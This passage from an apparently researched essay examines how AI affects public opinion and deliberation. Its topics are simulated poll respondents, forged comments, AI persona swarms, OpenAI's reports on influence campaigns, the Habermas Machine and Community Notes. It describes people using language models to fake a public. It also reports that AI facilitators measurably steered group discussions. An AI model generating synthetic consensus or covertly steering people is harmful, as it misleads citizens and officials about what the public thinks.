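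Wang and colleagues then gave the models one person's answers with another person's demographic details. The predictions mostly followed the demographic details. On one question about owning shares, the actual answers of people with high and middle incomes differed by 45 points. The typical model's answers differed by 51 points when grouped by the income in the prompt, but by only 2 points when grouped by the respondents' true incomes. The model largely gave the answers it associated with the stated income and made little use of the person's own answers.

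Larger models did better, but even the best reproduced only about 60 per cent of the differences in the inequality survey, against 82 per cent for the statistical model. The comparison slightly favours the statistical model, which had seen how other people answered the same question. A pollster with a new question has no such answers. The language models may also have had an advantage, because Pew ran the inequality survey in 2019 and its results could have been in their training data.

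A simulated sample can also get the total for every question right but combine the answers into people unlike the real ones. Suppose half a town wants a land tax and the same half wants to keep the swimming pool. A simulation could report 50 per cent support for each but have one half want the tax and the other half want the pool. A candidate who trusted it would think the two causes had different supporters. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measured this problem by treating each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and finding the nearest simulated person to each real one.

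For all six models in the study, some real people had no close match among the simulated ones. In the main tests, the models did worse than a crude method that drew each answer separately from the human totals, ignoring how answers go together. More advanced models, or more reasoning before each answer, brought some results close to the crude method's or past them, but none matched a statistical method that also used the correlations between pairs of questions. Models that can write a convincing speech for an anti-tax socialist Baptist therefore cannot reliably estimate how common such people are. Both comparison methods used the same data they were judged against, so they serve as benchmarks and not as alternatives for pollsters.

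Simulations tend to be less accurate for people whom majorities already overlook. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites an earlier study of Singapore in which simulation worked best for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much worse for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. *Emulating Public Opinion* (2025) reproduced broad patterns in Chile and found no strong demographic bias, though it did not test education or social class. It warns that trying to approximate minority views can lead to larger errors. *Synthetic social data* (2025) argues that models' answers vary too little and that even small, unrepresentative samples of people were often more accurate.

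New issues are probably the hardest test for simulated opinion. People have no opinion about a bill's new clause until somebody explains it, and they then form one partly by arguing. *Digital twins, synthetic data, and how to not fool yourself*, from the research consultancy PSB Insights, reports that digital twins fall back on familiar patterns when they evaluate unfamiliar ideas. A simulation of opinion on a land tax would draw on what people wrote about other taxes. Researchers can test a model on old questions, as Wang and colleagues recommend, but they can check its answers to a new question only by asking people, which is the expense they wanted to avoid.

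The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu objected to ordinary polls in the 1970s because they assume that everybody has an opinion and agrees on which questions are worth asking. Simulated polls have the same faults, and they also take away the few powers respondents had, such as refusing to answer, saying that the question makes no sense, or changing their minds after a quarrel with a neighbour. Officials who rely on simulations don't have to listen to anyone, whereas even the French Crown paid informers to listen to café talk.

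Mercier's powerful man, who claimed a public of his own that approved of him, could now generate that public and rerun it with a different description if he disliked the result. A survey company can still sensibly use simulated people to find badly worded questions before paying to survey real people, provided nobody publishes the simulated answers as the country's opinion.

### Citizens who do not exist

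A government or company that wants to show public support may fake it without using samples. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, asked for comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had sent about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people without their consent. A college student who wanted to keep the rules had sent more than 7 million under invented names.

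That happened before chatbots, and much of it was repeated text that investigators could spot. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2023) tested whether politicians would notice better forgeries. They sent about 32,000 letters to American state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The legislators replied to the machine-written letters only about two percentage points less often than to the students' letters. A reply commits a legislator to little, but the result shows that an invented constituent can get one from an office that reads its mail.

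In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of groups of AI personas that work together under one operator. Older networks of automated accounts were easier to detect because they repeated the same script. The personas could hold different conversations in different communities, remember them, and adjust to the replies. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about "synthetic consensus", the false appearance that many people share a view. People often judge a view by how many others seem to hold it, and it is reasonable to give a thousand apparently independent voices more weight than one. If a single operator writes all thousand, readers who give them that weight are reasoning sensibly from false evidence.

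Schroeder and colleagues also expect harm to people who don't believe what machine-run accounts post. A politician or journalist might withdraw from public life after a flood of abuse that looked like popular outrage. Once users suspect that many accounts are machines, they may retreat into private groups or trust only celebrities, and ordinary people would then be heard less. The paper presents most of this as a forecast.

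Čerepinko's *AI Agents and the Public Sphere* is gloomier, and cites an estimate that bots already generate more than half of internet traffic and malicious bots 37 per cent. Those figures are weak evidence about debate, because they include traffic from software that indexes pages or scrapes prices.

In January 2026, an entrepreneur opened Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and people may only watch. *Chatty Machines and Silent Humans* (Cho, 2026), published in a South Korean newspaper three days after Habermas died, argues that such networks threaten to turn people from participants into observers, returning them to the position of the subjects who watched Louis XIV get out of bed. Cho concedes that people may have intervened in the agents' conversations. When the security company Wiz examined Moltbook's database, it found about 1.5 million agents but only 17,000 human owners,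 and nothing that stopped a person from posting as an agent. Nobody on Moltbook claims to speak for citizens, so it would affect the sixth condition only if somebody quoted its agents as though they spoke for citizens.

### How far the campaigns reached

OpenAI occasionally reports on propagandists who use ChatGPT, and its reports allow some comparison of how much they produce with how many people they reach. It published the latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on 8 October 2026. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the two campaigns. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, and one of those outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook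 followers. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The local researchers it employed wrote much of what it published, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but they used it mostly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In those reports they claimed to have sent schools in Lima a forged official email about events honouring a Ukrainian nationalist. Newspapers in Peru and Poland carried matching stories, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

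OpenAI rates a campaign's reach on a scale from 1 to 6 that Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company's investigations team. A campaign that stays within one online community scores 1, one that the mainstream media pick up scores 4, one that public figures amplify scores 5, and one that provokes a policy response or a call for violence scores 6. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI gave the Russian operation a 5, the highest rating it has ever given. The Iranian articles got a 4 and the Iranian comments a 2. The scale doesn't measure how many people believed a story.

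In these cases, automation helped least with reaching people. The Iranian comments were the easiest to mass-produce and reached the fewest people, while the articles spread because human editors accepted them. OpenAI says that, of the 30 campaigns it has exposed, those that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. *Cheap Tricks*, by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, also finds that some mass-produced AI propaganda gets little engagement.

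OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes operators who built a fake think tank with a national sovereignty index that favoured Russia. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on its website, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* notes that the think tank's listed experts included at least three of the Council's own current or former experts, who had never heard of it. Most posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI put its reach at the low end of category 3. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments blaming data centres for the electricity bills of average families. OpenAI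 found no evidence that the comments had spread meaningfully.

These ratings can be wrong in both directions. The Russian operators in Latin America took credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to impress their superior, much as police spies in Paris had their own reasons for reporting sedition. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) acknowledged that an earlier rating had relied on partnerships that were probably fictional. In the other direction, OpenAI sees only the people it catches using its own models, so a careful operator running a model on a private computer would not appear in these reports.

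### People behind the machines

In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Öffentlichkeit*, the media theorist Felix Stalder (2026) rejects the idea that AI is taking over the public sphere. He argues that AI is not autonomous and will not become so, but that people use it to shape public debate in their own interest. OpenAI's evidence on present campaigns supports him, since people chose the targets, forged the identities and reported to a boss. OpenAI says the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Stalder's prediction that AI will not become autonomous is less secure, because Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to hand more control to the software over time.

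The sceptics can also point out that earlier campaigns achieved little. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material in Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, and that researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They reply that human labour, blunt messages and slow adjustment limited the operation, and that language models remove those limits. But the Iranian operators had cheap labour and fluent prose and still couldn't get people to read their comments, so attention seems to have been scarcer than either. Velez and colleagues met the same difficulty when their covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to mention a basic income.

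But these studies mostly measure whether propaganda changed its readers' opinions. The sixth condition also concerns what politicians and journalists believe the public thinks, and a campaign can mislead them without persuading any voters. A legislator who gets two hundred letters about a land tax may vote differently even if nobody in the district has changed their mind. Few researchers have measured this kind of influence, so the evidence of small effects applies mainly to readers' opinions.

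The deception is as old as the ministers' anonymous pamphlets and the verses that courtiers passed off as popular talk. The most obvious change is the lower cost. A minister needed writers, a printer and hawkers, whereas a student could send the American regulator 7 million comments, and a language model can now word each one differently. This volume matters a great deal to an office that counts letters, but less than it seems where readers ignore most of the output.

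The ability to check who is behind a published opinion has moved to a few companies, which decide what to look for and what to publish. Paris police often found the author of a libel, and rivals such as Linguet could denounce a false public in print. Today, the best evidence about a false account is in the records of the platform or the AI company. OpenAI could see that the operators of the false think tank wrote their instructions to ChatGPT in Russian and told it to hide any sign of their origin, but readers saw only the finished posts.

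Other people have to guess whether a message came from a person or a machine, and some of their guesses will hurt real citizens. Schroeder and colleagues expect genuine users to be accused of being bots. Pew's screening test went wrong in a similar way when voter records led it to discard valid respondents. A minister who receives a thousand angry letters can now say that a machine wrote them, much as Linguet told Louis XVI that the opinion alarming him was a phantom. The magistrates Linguet attacked could reply under names well known in Paris, but a tenant who complains about her rent may have to prove she is a real person before her complaint is considered.

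## AI systems built to help people deliberate

A language model can read a thousand letters from real constituents as well as write a thousand from invented ones. Supporters of machine mediation start from this ability to read, because discussion has always been hard to organise for more than a few people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the political scientist James Fishkin thinks a democracy has to trade equal voices, wide participation and careful discussion against one another. An election gives everyone an equal vote but involves no discussion. An online forum lets anyone talk, but organised groups can dominate it. A citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that meets to discuss a policy, combines equality with discussion, but only for the few people who are invited.

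### Plainer language and calmer replies

The least disputed uses of AI make it easier for people to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project for migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities. Its researchers found that between 92 and 96 per cent of the sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. Their software rewrote a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" among "males" and "females" to say how long boys and girls born in Scotland were expected to live. It also rounded 76.8 years to 77, a small loss of precision that could matter in a document about pensions.

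Sharoff also wants language models to turn people's stories into the structured arguments that officials take seriously. This would help a tenant who knows how damp affects a child's lungs but has never written to a committee. Nancy Fraser would probably object that the tenant is still adopting the dominant group's manners, even if a model writes the argument.

*Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) identifies 23 non-profit or open-source discussion tools that already used AI, and 36 tasks that AI might do. Many of these tasks address overload. When a city asks residents for ideas, for example, so many posts can arrive that people add their own without reading anyone else's. Software can group the duplicates. The paper also describes an experiment in which an assistant based on GPT-3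 suggested rewordings to people arguing in pairs about gun control. The conversations improved, and people felt better understood by their opponents.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built by researchers at Google DeepMind. It works like a "caucus mediator", who meets each party privately and then proposes something that all of them might accept. For example, it could mediate among five people considering whether to lower the voting age to 16.

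1. Each person has five minutes to write a private opinion with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. One language model reads the five opinions and drafts a number of possible group statements, perhaps 32.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts. The software combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes, and shows the group the most successful drafts.
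4. The participants rank those drafts themselves. Each then privately writes a criticism of the winner.
5. The first model uses the criticisms to write new drafts, the second predicts the rankings again, and the participants rank the revised statements. Finally they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The counting method in step 3 has to work even when some drafts are nearly the same. If three of the five people favour a compromise and the model has written three almost identical versions of it, their first choices might split evenly among those versions. A rival draft with two first choices would then win a simple vote. The Machine instead counts full rankings, using a method that prevents near-copies from splitting the vote.

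Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model. The researchers trained the first on statements that participants had rated highly and the second on participants' rankings. By removing parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the Machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator, with some training and a large bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the Machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The Machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found the Machine's statements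 clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no better at including the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show that the Machine would beat a professional.

The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a proposal, so a group in which 80 per cent agree and 20 per cent disagree scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points after groups used the Machine. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their agreement did not change.

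Tessler and colleagues describe one group as having exchanged views without mediation. But its members could not reply to one another, so the study does not compare the Habermas Machine with ordinary conversation. Participants' views also converged similarly after the human mediators' best statements, which suggests that private mediation may matter more than AI.

In the groups that disagreed at the start, the minority made up 29 per cent on average. By the researchers' measure, the Machine's first statements gave minority opinions the same weight, and its revised statements gave them 36 per cent. People's own views still moved more often towards the majority than towards the minority.

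In the spring of 2023, 200 people who resembled the British population in age, ethnicity, class and region used the Machine in three weekly sessions. All the groups discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that bias in the Machine explained the shifts.

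### Agreement without argument

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the participants never argue with each other. Each person works alone, writing twice and evaluating twice per question. The process must also end with a statement, so a group cannot conclude that its positions are irreconcilable. In his 2022 essay, Habermas, whose name the researchers borrowed, had called consensus in the wider public unattainable. He wanted speakers to aim at agreement when they give reasons, even if they never reached it.

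The researchers partly answer this by saying that a statement may record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. But the software still chooses drafts by predicting how highly people will rank them, and a mediator who wants everyone to sign tends to choose wording that each side can interpret in its own way. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but thinks using it to generate consensus raises doubts about the nature of the agreement and about moral inclusivity. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe's worry is that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating.

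Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, makes a related objection to the evidence. A high ranking shows that people liked a statement, but it cannot show whether they reasoned their way to common ground or the software found wording vague enough for everybody. He proposes to measure reasoning with the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists have used in citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations about a subject and rank some policies, both before and after the discussion. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their policy rankings are, each as a correlation between −1 and 1. The formula is:

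Index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

Suppose two members of an assembly on a land tax have a correlation of 0.6 on the considerations but only 0.1 on the policies. The gap is 0.5, so the index is 0. If they discuss the tax and their correlation on the policies rises to 0.5, the gap falls to 0.1 and the index rises to 0.8. A pair with correlations of −0.7 on both would score 1, the maximum, because their disagreement about the tax follows from what they care about. The index therefore gives high scores to disagreements that people understand, which fits Habermas's later view better than the Machine's agreement score does.

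Flechtner applied this index to groups of five AI agents that discussed 12 subjects from real citizens' assemblies. Of the 1,980 runs, 1,320 included a discussion. On a measure of manners and reason-giving, the agents scored 2.94 out of 4, close to the 2.98 scored by people in a European deliberative poll. But their index rose by only about 0.03, even when the instructions spelled out how to deliberate, compared with 0.10 for people in the assemblies. The gains were largest on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. On some ethically contested subjects, such as healthcare reform in Switzerland, the index fell.

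The agents' initial views were also only about a third as varied as those of human participants. People's answers moved closer together during their assemblies, while the agents' moved slightly apart. In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents opposing value profiles based on real participants. The profiles made the groups more varied than human ones but did not improve their index.

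None of these experiments tested the Habermas Machine, in which people supply the opinions and vote on the results, so the lack of variety among AI agents is a weak objection to it. But Flechtner's point about rankings does not depend on experiments, and he says only that the Machine's results are underdetermined, not that they are wrong. Researchers could settle much of the question by using the index to compare people who use the Machine with people who talk face to face.

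There is some evidence that the Machine passes on participants' reasons. In a further experiment, 245 people wrote criticisms and then ranked new statements from two versions of the Machine, only one of which had been given the criticisms. They ranked that version's statements higher. An objection from one member can thus change the text that another member reads. The lion's head at Button's Coffee House also passed on what readers had written privately, but the regulars then discussed it with one another.

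### Live groups and AI stand-ins

A later study gives reason to put less weight on people's preference for AI mediation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people chatted in groups of three about how to divide a total of $7,200 in real donations among charities, most of them with an AI facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly improve consensus, yet participants consistently preferred to have one, mainly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive. Neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that participation had become more equal. The facilitators also measurably steered the groups. Live facilitation differs from drafting statements, so these findings do not contradict the 2024 results, but they show that people can value a mediator for a benefit it has not given them.

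Others want to spare participants the work. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that an AI mediator saves the mediator's time but people must still read, write and come back as a discussion develops, so it has AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. Flechtner's results are directly relevant, because these representatives would have to integrate views that differ as much as people's do. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), researchers had AI agents replay the discussions of 100 human groups. Between 52 and 57 per cent of the human groups reached full consensus, and the AI groups did so far more often.

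In a later paper, Tessler and colleagues propose a way to involve more people without replacing them. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The Machine would write a statement for each table, merge the statements of ten tables at a time, and then merge the ten results. They warn that a statement for a thousand people could become short and bland, and that it would be hard to check whether it contained opinions no resident had expressed.

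France tried something similar in 1789, when district assemblies merged the parishes' lists of grievances into general ones and lost many of the peasants' particular complaints. Residents at the virtual tables could at least inspect the statement at each stage and see where their point had dropped out, which few peasants could do.

### Notes that both camps accept

The Habermas Machine has run only in experiments, but Community Notes, a tool that rewards agreement across political camps, is already in public use on X. Twitter, as X was then called, launched it in 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes to correct or add context to a post, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Software then decides which notes everyone sees beneath the post.

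A simple majority would let the larger camp publish whatever it liked. The software instead tries to explain every rating with a formula, which *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out term by term:

Predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the general tendency of all raters to find notes helpful, and i(rater) is how generous this rater is. The last term accounts for shared viewpoint by multiplying the rater's and the note's positions f on a scale. The product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. Whatever approval remains goes into i(note), the note's general helpfulness, and X shows the note if i(note) is at least 0.40. The software works out the positions from who agrees with whom, without data on which party a rater supports.

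Suppose a post claims that a new land tax will apply to every garden in the country. One note quotes the clause that exempts small gardens. Another calls the post's author a mouthpiece for landlords. In this invented example, 1,000 people rate both notes, of whom 900 support the tax (f = +1) and 100 oppose it (f = −1). All raters are equally generous, so i(rater) is 0, and μ is 0.30.

| | Note quoting the clause | Note attacking the author |
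|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the tax who find it helpful | 90% | 100% |
| Opponents who find it helpful | 70% | 10% |
| All 1,000 raters | 88% | 91% |
| Viewpoint, f(note) | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| General helpfulness, i(note) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Result | Shown | Not shown |

For the first note, the formula predicts 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.90 among supporters and 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.70 among opponents. The attack would win a simple vote, but the formula attributes much of its popularity to the supporters' viewpoint. X's ranked feed would not penalize the attack for this, since a predicted like adds the same number of points whoever gives it.

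According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the actual formula treats every note as if it began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, which stops a few friends from pushing a note through. By this arithmetic, the note about the clause would need about 36 ratings to reach 0.40, and a note whose true helpfulness was 0.42 would need about 180. The researchers counted 529,847 notes that passed every other test in the core formula and went unpublished only because this score was too low.

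Ratings take time to collect, and posts spread quickly. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that a post's reposts fell by about 46 per cent once a note appeared beneath it, but by only about 12 per cent over the post's whole life, because much of the sharing had already happened.

X has opened the system to AI-written notes, partly to speed it up. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared a language model's notes with human ones. X showed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human notes, and the AI notes it showed took a median of 7.4 hours to qualify, against 5.9 hours for the human ones. But raters judged only 1.1 per cent of the AI notes unhelpful, against 4.1 per cent of the human notes, and the average helpfulness scores were almost the same. The AI submitted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, and the formula penalises notes with fewer ratings.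 Even so, the AI got a larger share of its notes published than 85 per cent of individual human writers did.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) presents X's interface for AI writers and a writer built on it, and reports improvements in speed and in the number of notes shown. According to the headline of an article it cites from Indicator, a publication about online deception, eight AI bots write half of all Community Notes. People still decide which notes appear by rating them, which seems a sensible division of labour as long as the raters are in fact people.

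The formula's main weakness is that it treats agreement as a sign of quality. If one camp rejects a true correction, readers never see it, however good its sources. Notes are therefore least likely to appear on the subjects that divide people most. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that X places each rater on a single scale to avoid reading patterns into sparse data. A country may also divide by region or religion, and agreement across the main political divide may not extend across those divides.

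The Community Notes formula doesn't include discussion between raters and a note's critics either, so Flechtner's objection to the Machine's rankings applies here too. But Community Notes has a more modest aim, which is to decide whether a correction deserves space, a decision an editor would otherwise make alone. X publishes the code and the ratings, and *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7 per cent of the system's decisions from them. Readers could not check a newspaper editor's decisions so thoroughly, although an editor could explain one to a reader who telephoned.

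### Recruited groups and an open public

These tools do more for the disregard of status than for Habermas's other conditions. A participant in the Habermas Machine doesn't learn whether an objection came from a surgeon or a cleaner, and each person's ranking counts equally. The Community Notes formula doesn't include a rater's number of followers. In a later paper, Tessler and colleagues identify one way that status could matter again. If the second model predicts preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, the simulated election will represent them badly, and they may never find out why.

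Access is harder to judge from studies that recruit their participants. Sharoff reports a survey of 1,850 Germans in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI facilitated it, especially if they distrusted AI. An open process with an AI mediator might therefore lose sceptics before it began, and satisfaction among participants might then look high because the sceptics were missing.

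The tools can supply shared topics, as the assembly's nine questions did, but somebody has to choose them. For the Machine's experiments, a language model generated questions from examples that the researchers had written, and the researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández notes that the examples asked about horoscopes and corporate taxes, and suggests that they could have asked about regulating technology companies. A public body could avoid this fault in the experiments, since the Machine would work equally well on questions that citizens chose. Google's ownership of the Machine is a more lasting problem for the condition that the public sphere be independent of the market.

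When software drafts a group's statement, no member is accountable for it because no member wrote it. Zaghouani proposes that the software link each clause to the contributions behind it. To test a link, the software would remove one person's contribution, generate the text again and check whether the clause changed. Participants could then challenge clauses that misrepresented them, usually up to three per round, and the group would have the final vote. Zaghouani presents this as a design to be tested, but it addresses the problem more directly than a better drafting model would.

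The experiments show that strangers who discuss vetted questions in good faith, with nothing at stake, can often accept a common text. Open public debate also includes people who are trying to win. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on net neutrality rules in 2017, most of those it received were fake. Even a perfectly fair mediator summarising them would have mostly reported what the forgers wanted. Organisers would have to check who was taking part, which is easy with 200 recruits but hard with a whole country.

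The experimental groups also had no way to take their opinions beyond the group. Palomo Hernández argues that parties, unions and associations connect small discussions with the wider public, and that the Machine leaves them out and deals only with individuals. Zaghouani cites a related complaint that technical fixes of this kind depoliticise participation. A tenants' association can take a demand to the council and come back the following year to ask what happened, but five strangers who have approved a paragraph about rents cannot, because they don't know one another's names. The objection is strongest against using the Machine as a substitute for associations, which could also use it themselves to find out what their members think.

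Tessler and colleagues' later paper opens with a consultation that did change policy. In the early 2000s, critics in the United States complained that the system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair. Over 20 years and many rounds of debate, patients, doctors and advocates produced a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised. AI could have shortened the reading and drafting, but Tessler and colleagues don't show how much of the 20 years went on that work and how much on bargaining between groups of patients who stood to gain or lose a place in the queue.

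## Feeds and chatbots as public-sphere infrastructure

Habermas described the public sphere's infrastructure as the journalists and media companies that determine the scope and quality of public communication. Google owns the Habermas Machine and X runs Community Notes, so even the tools that help people agree depend on companies with other business interests.

In Habermas's account, politicians, lobbyists, public relations agencies and civic groups supply topics, and media staff decide what to pass on and in what form. Voters give some of those topics their attention, talk them over and eventually vote. Habermas thinks that initiatives start in face-to-face talk, but that only mass communication can condense "the noise of voices" into opinions that have an effect.

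Habermas's two remarks about platforms, that they do not select content and that algorithms steer them, conflict less if the first is about responsibility and the second about power. Nobody at X has approved the thirty-five posts in a user's feed or will answer for them. But when Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, the share of political posts in people's feeds changed at once.

Power is the better test of infrastructure. A system qualifies if its operators can change whom public communication reaches, or how good that communication is, for a large part of a country, and if citizens cannot easily avoid their influence. Feeds clearly meet this test on reach. The evidence on quality is weaker, since experiments on live feeds found mostly small effects. Avoiding feeds also takes more than closing an account, because people who have never used Facebook may still read a newspaper whose editors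 choose stories with Facebook in mind. Habermas cites research by Otfried Jarren and Renate Fischer, who describe newsrooms that used to argue about politics and now mainly coordinate the sourcing and distribution of content.

Chatbots are a less certain case. Only 1 per cent of people call AI their main source of news, so chatbots now have little effect on reach. They affect quality more, because they rewrite what journalists have published. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the European Union, about a third of the population, though nobody outside the company knows how many of them ask about public affairs. If those users come to rely on the answers instead of the articles, chatbots will pass the test on reach as well.

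### The imperial post

Infrastructure can shape public discussion without anyone editing what is said. In early modern Europe, rulers set up postal routes because they needed regular letters to govern. The Roman empire had kept its couriers for the state, but the post of the Holy Roman Empire carried letters for the public from the sixteenth century. Gestrich, following the historian Wolfgang Behringer, describes how printers who had published books of news twice a year began to print weekly newspapers once news arrived on fixed days. The first weekly came out in Strasbourg in 1605, printed by Carolus, who wanted to spread knowledge and reason. The postmasters neither wrote nor chose his news, but he could not have published weekly without their timetable.

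Rulers found the postal network hard to control once it had grown and connected to routes abroad. Contemporaries compared it to a machine that would break if anyone took out a wheel. When the Emperor tried to interfere, his postmasters persuaded him that the system had a logic of its own and that he should leave it alone.

Governments opened letters sent by post, and the French Crown could bar a newspaper from the mail, but only in France. The postal network's limited independence came from its many operators, who needed one another's routes.

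Feeds resemble the postal service in that their owners built them for one purpose, selling advertising, and the public uses them for another. They differ in how they are controlled. X can change how much a like counts for every user at once without breaking any other company's service. Bluesky, a smaller social network, is closer to the postal service because it runs on an open protocol and lets users choose among feeds that other people have written. Chatbots have several competing owners, and a user can switch between them in a minute. The leading models still tend to lean the same way on political issues, although this competition should produce some variety.

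### Owners and governments

Diez and Beer (2026), in *The Infrastructural Transformation of the Public*, point out that Habermas's 1962 book is about newspapers, postal systems, property and coffee houses with proprietors. He knew then that the public sphere had owners. In their view, he spent the next sixty years moving away from that insight, first towards the conditions of speech and then towards those of legal procedure. They also warn that public ownership does not make a system democratic if nobody can inspect or contest how it works.

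Habermas does not object to private ownership itself, since private companies own most newspapers and pay for them largely with advertising. He distinguishes newspapers from platforms by what they sell. A newspaper can sell advertising space only if people want to read it, and he thinks its articles must meet standards of truth and relevance that the advertiser does not set. A platform sells the use of data its customers leave behind, which it can collect whatever they are looking at. This account is generous to newspapers, many of which have sold scandal since the days of the Paris lawyers' briefs, but it is right about ranking on X, where the formula gives points for predicted reactions and none for accuracy.

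Chatbot companies depended less on advertisers when most of their revenue came from subscriptions. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that it would sell advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe. An advertisement beside an answer about a land tax does no more harm than one beside a newspaper article about it. But if a property company could influence the answer itself, the reader would have no published version to compare it with.

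Governments have also tried to control these systems. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, Congress passed a law in 2024 that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the American service or close it, partly because it feared that the Chinese government could manipulate the feed. A joint venture whose investors include Oracle, an American software company, took over the service in January 2026. Louis XVI's ministers paid pamphleteers and stopped newspapers at the border, but they did not own the presses that printed their opponents. By contrast, Elon Musk owned X while advising President Trump for several months in 2025, so the man who controlled how X ranked posts also belonged to the government that users were discussing.

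### The Digital Services Act

European law imposes much less liability on platforms than Habermas wants. He compares the liability he has in mind to the duty of broadcasters and newspapers to correct false reports. Under European law, a platform is not liable for a user's illegal post until it knows about the post, and most false statements about politics are legal. Full liability would also have a drawback that Habermas does not discuss. A company liable for every post would check posts before publishing them and would probably reject many from strangers, which would damage open access.

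The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 instead imposes duties on the largest services. According to Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway in London, these duties begin when a service reaches about 45 million people a month, or 10 per cent of the EU's population. The companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks to elections, media pluralism and civic discourse, a term the Act does not define. They must then reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to data. They must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiles of users. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

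The European Commission had issued three fines by 6 November 2026, according to its list. Two went to online marketplaces, €200 million to Temu and €550 million to AliExpress. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for selling blue check marks that looked like proof of identity, keeping an inadequate register of advertisements and obstructing researchers who wanted public data. These failures make it harder to know who is speaking and to check what the platform does, but the fine did not concern the effect of X's ranking on debate. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems in January 2026.

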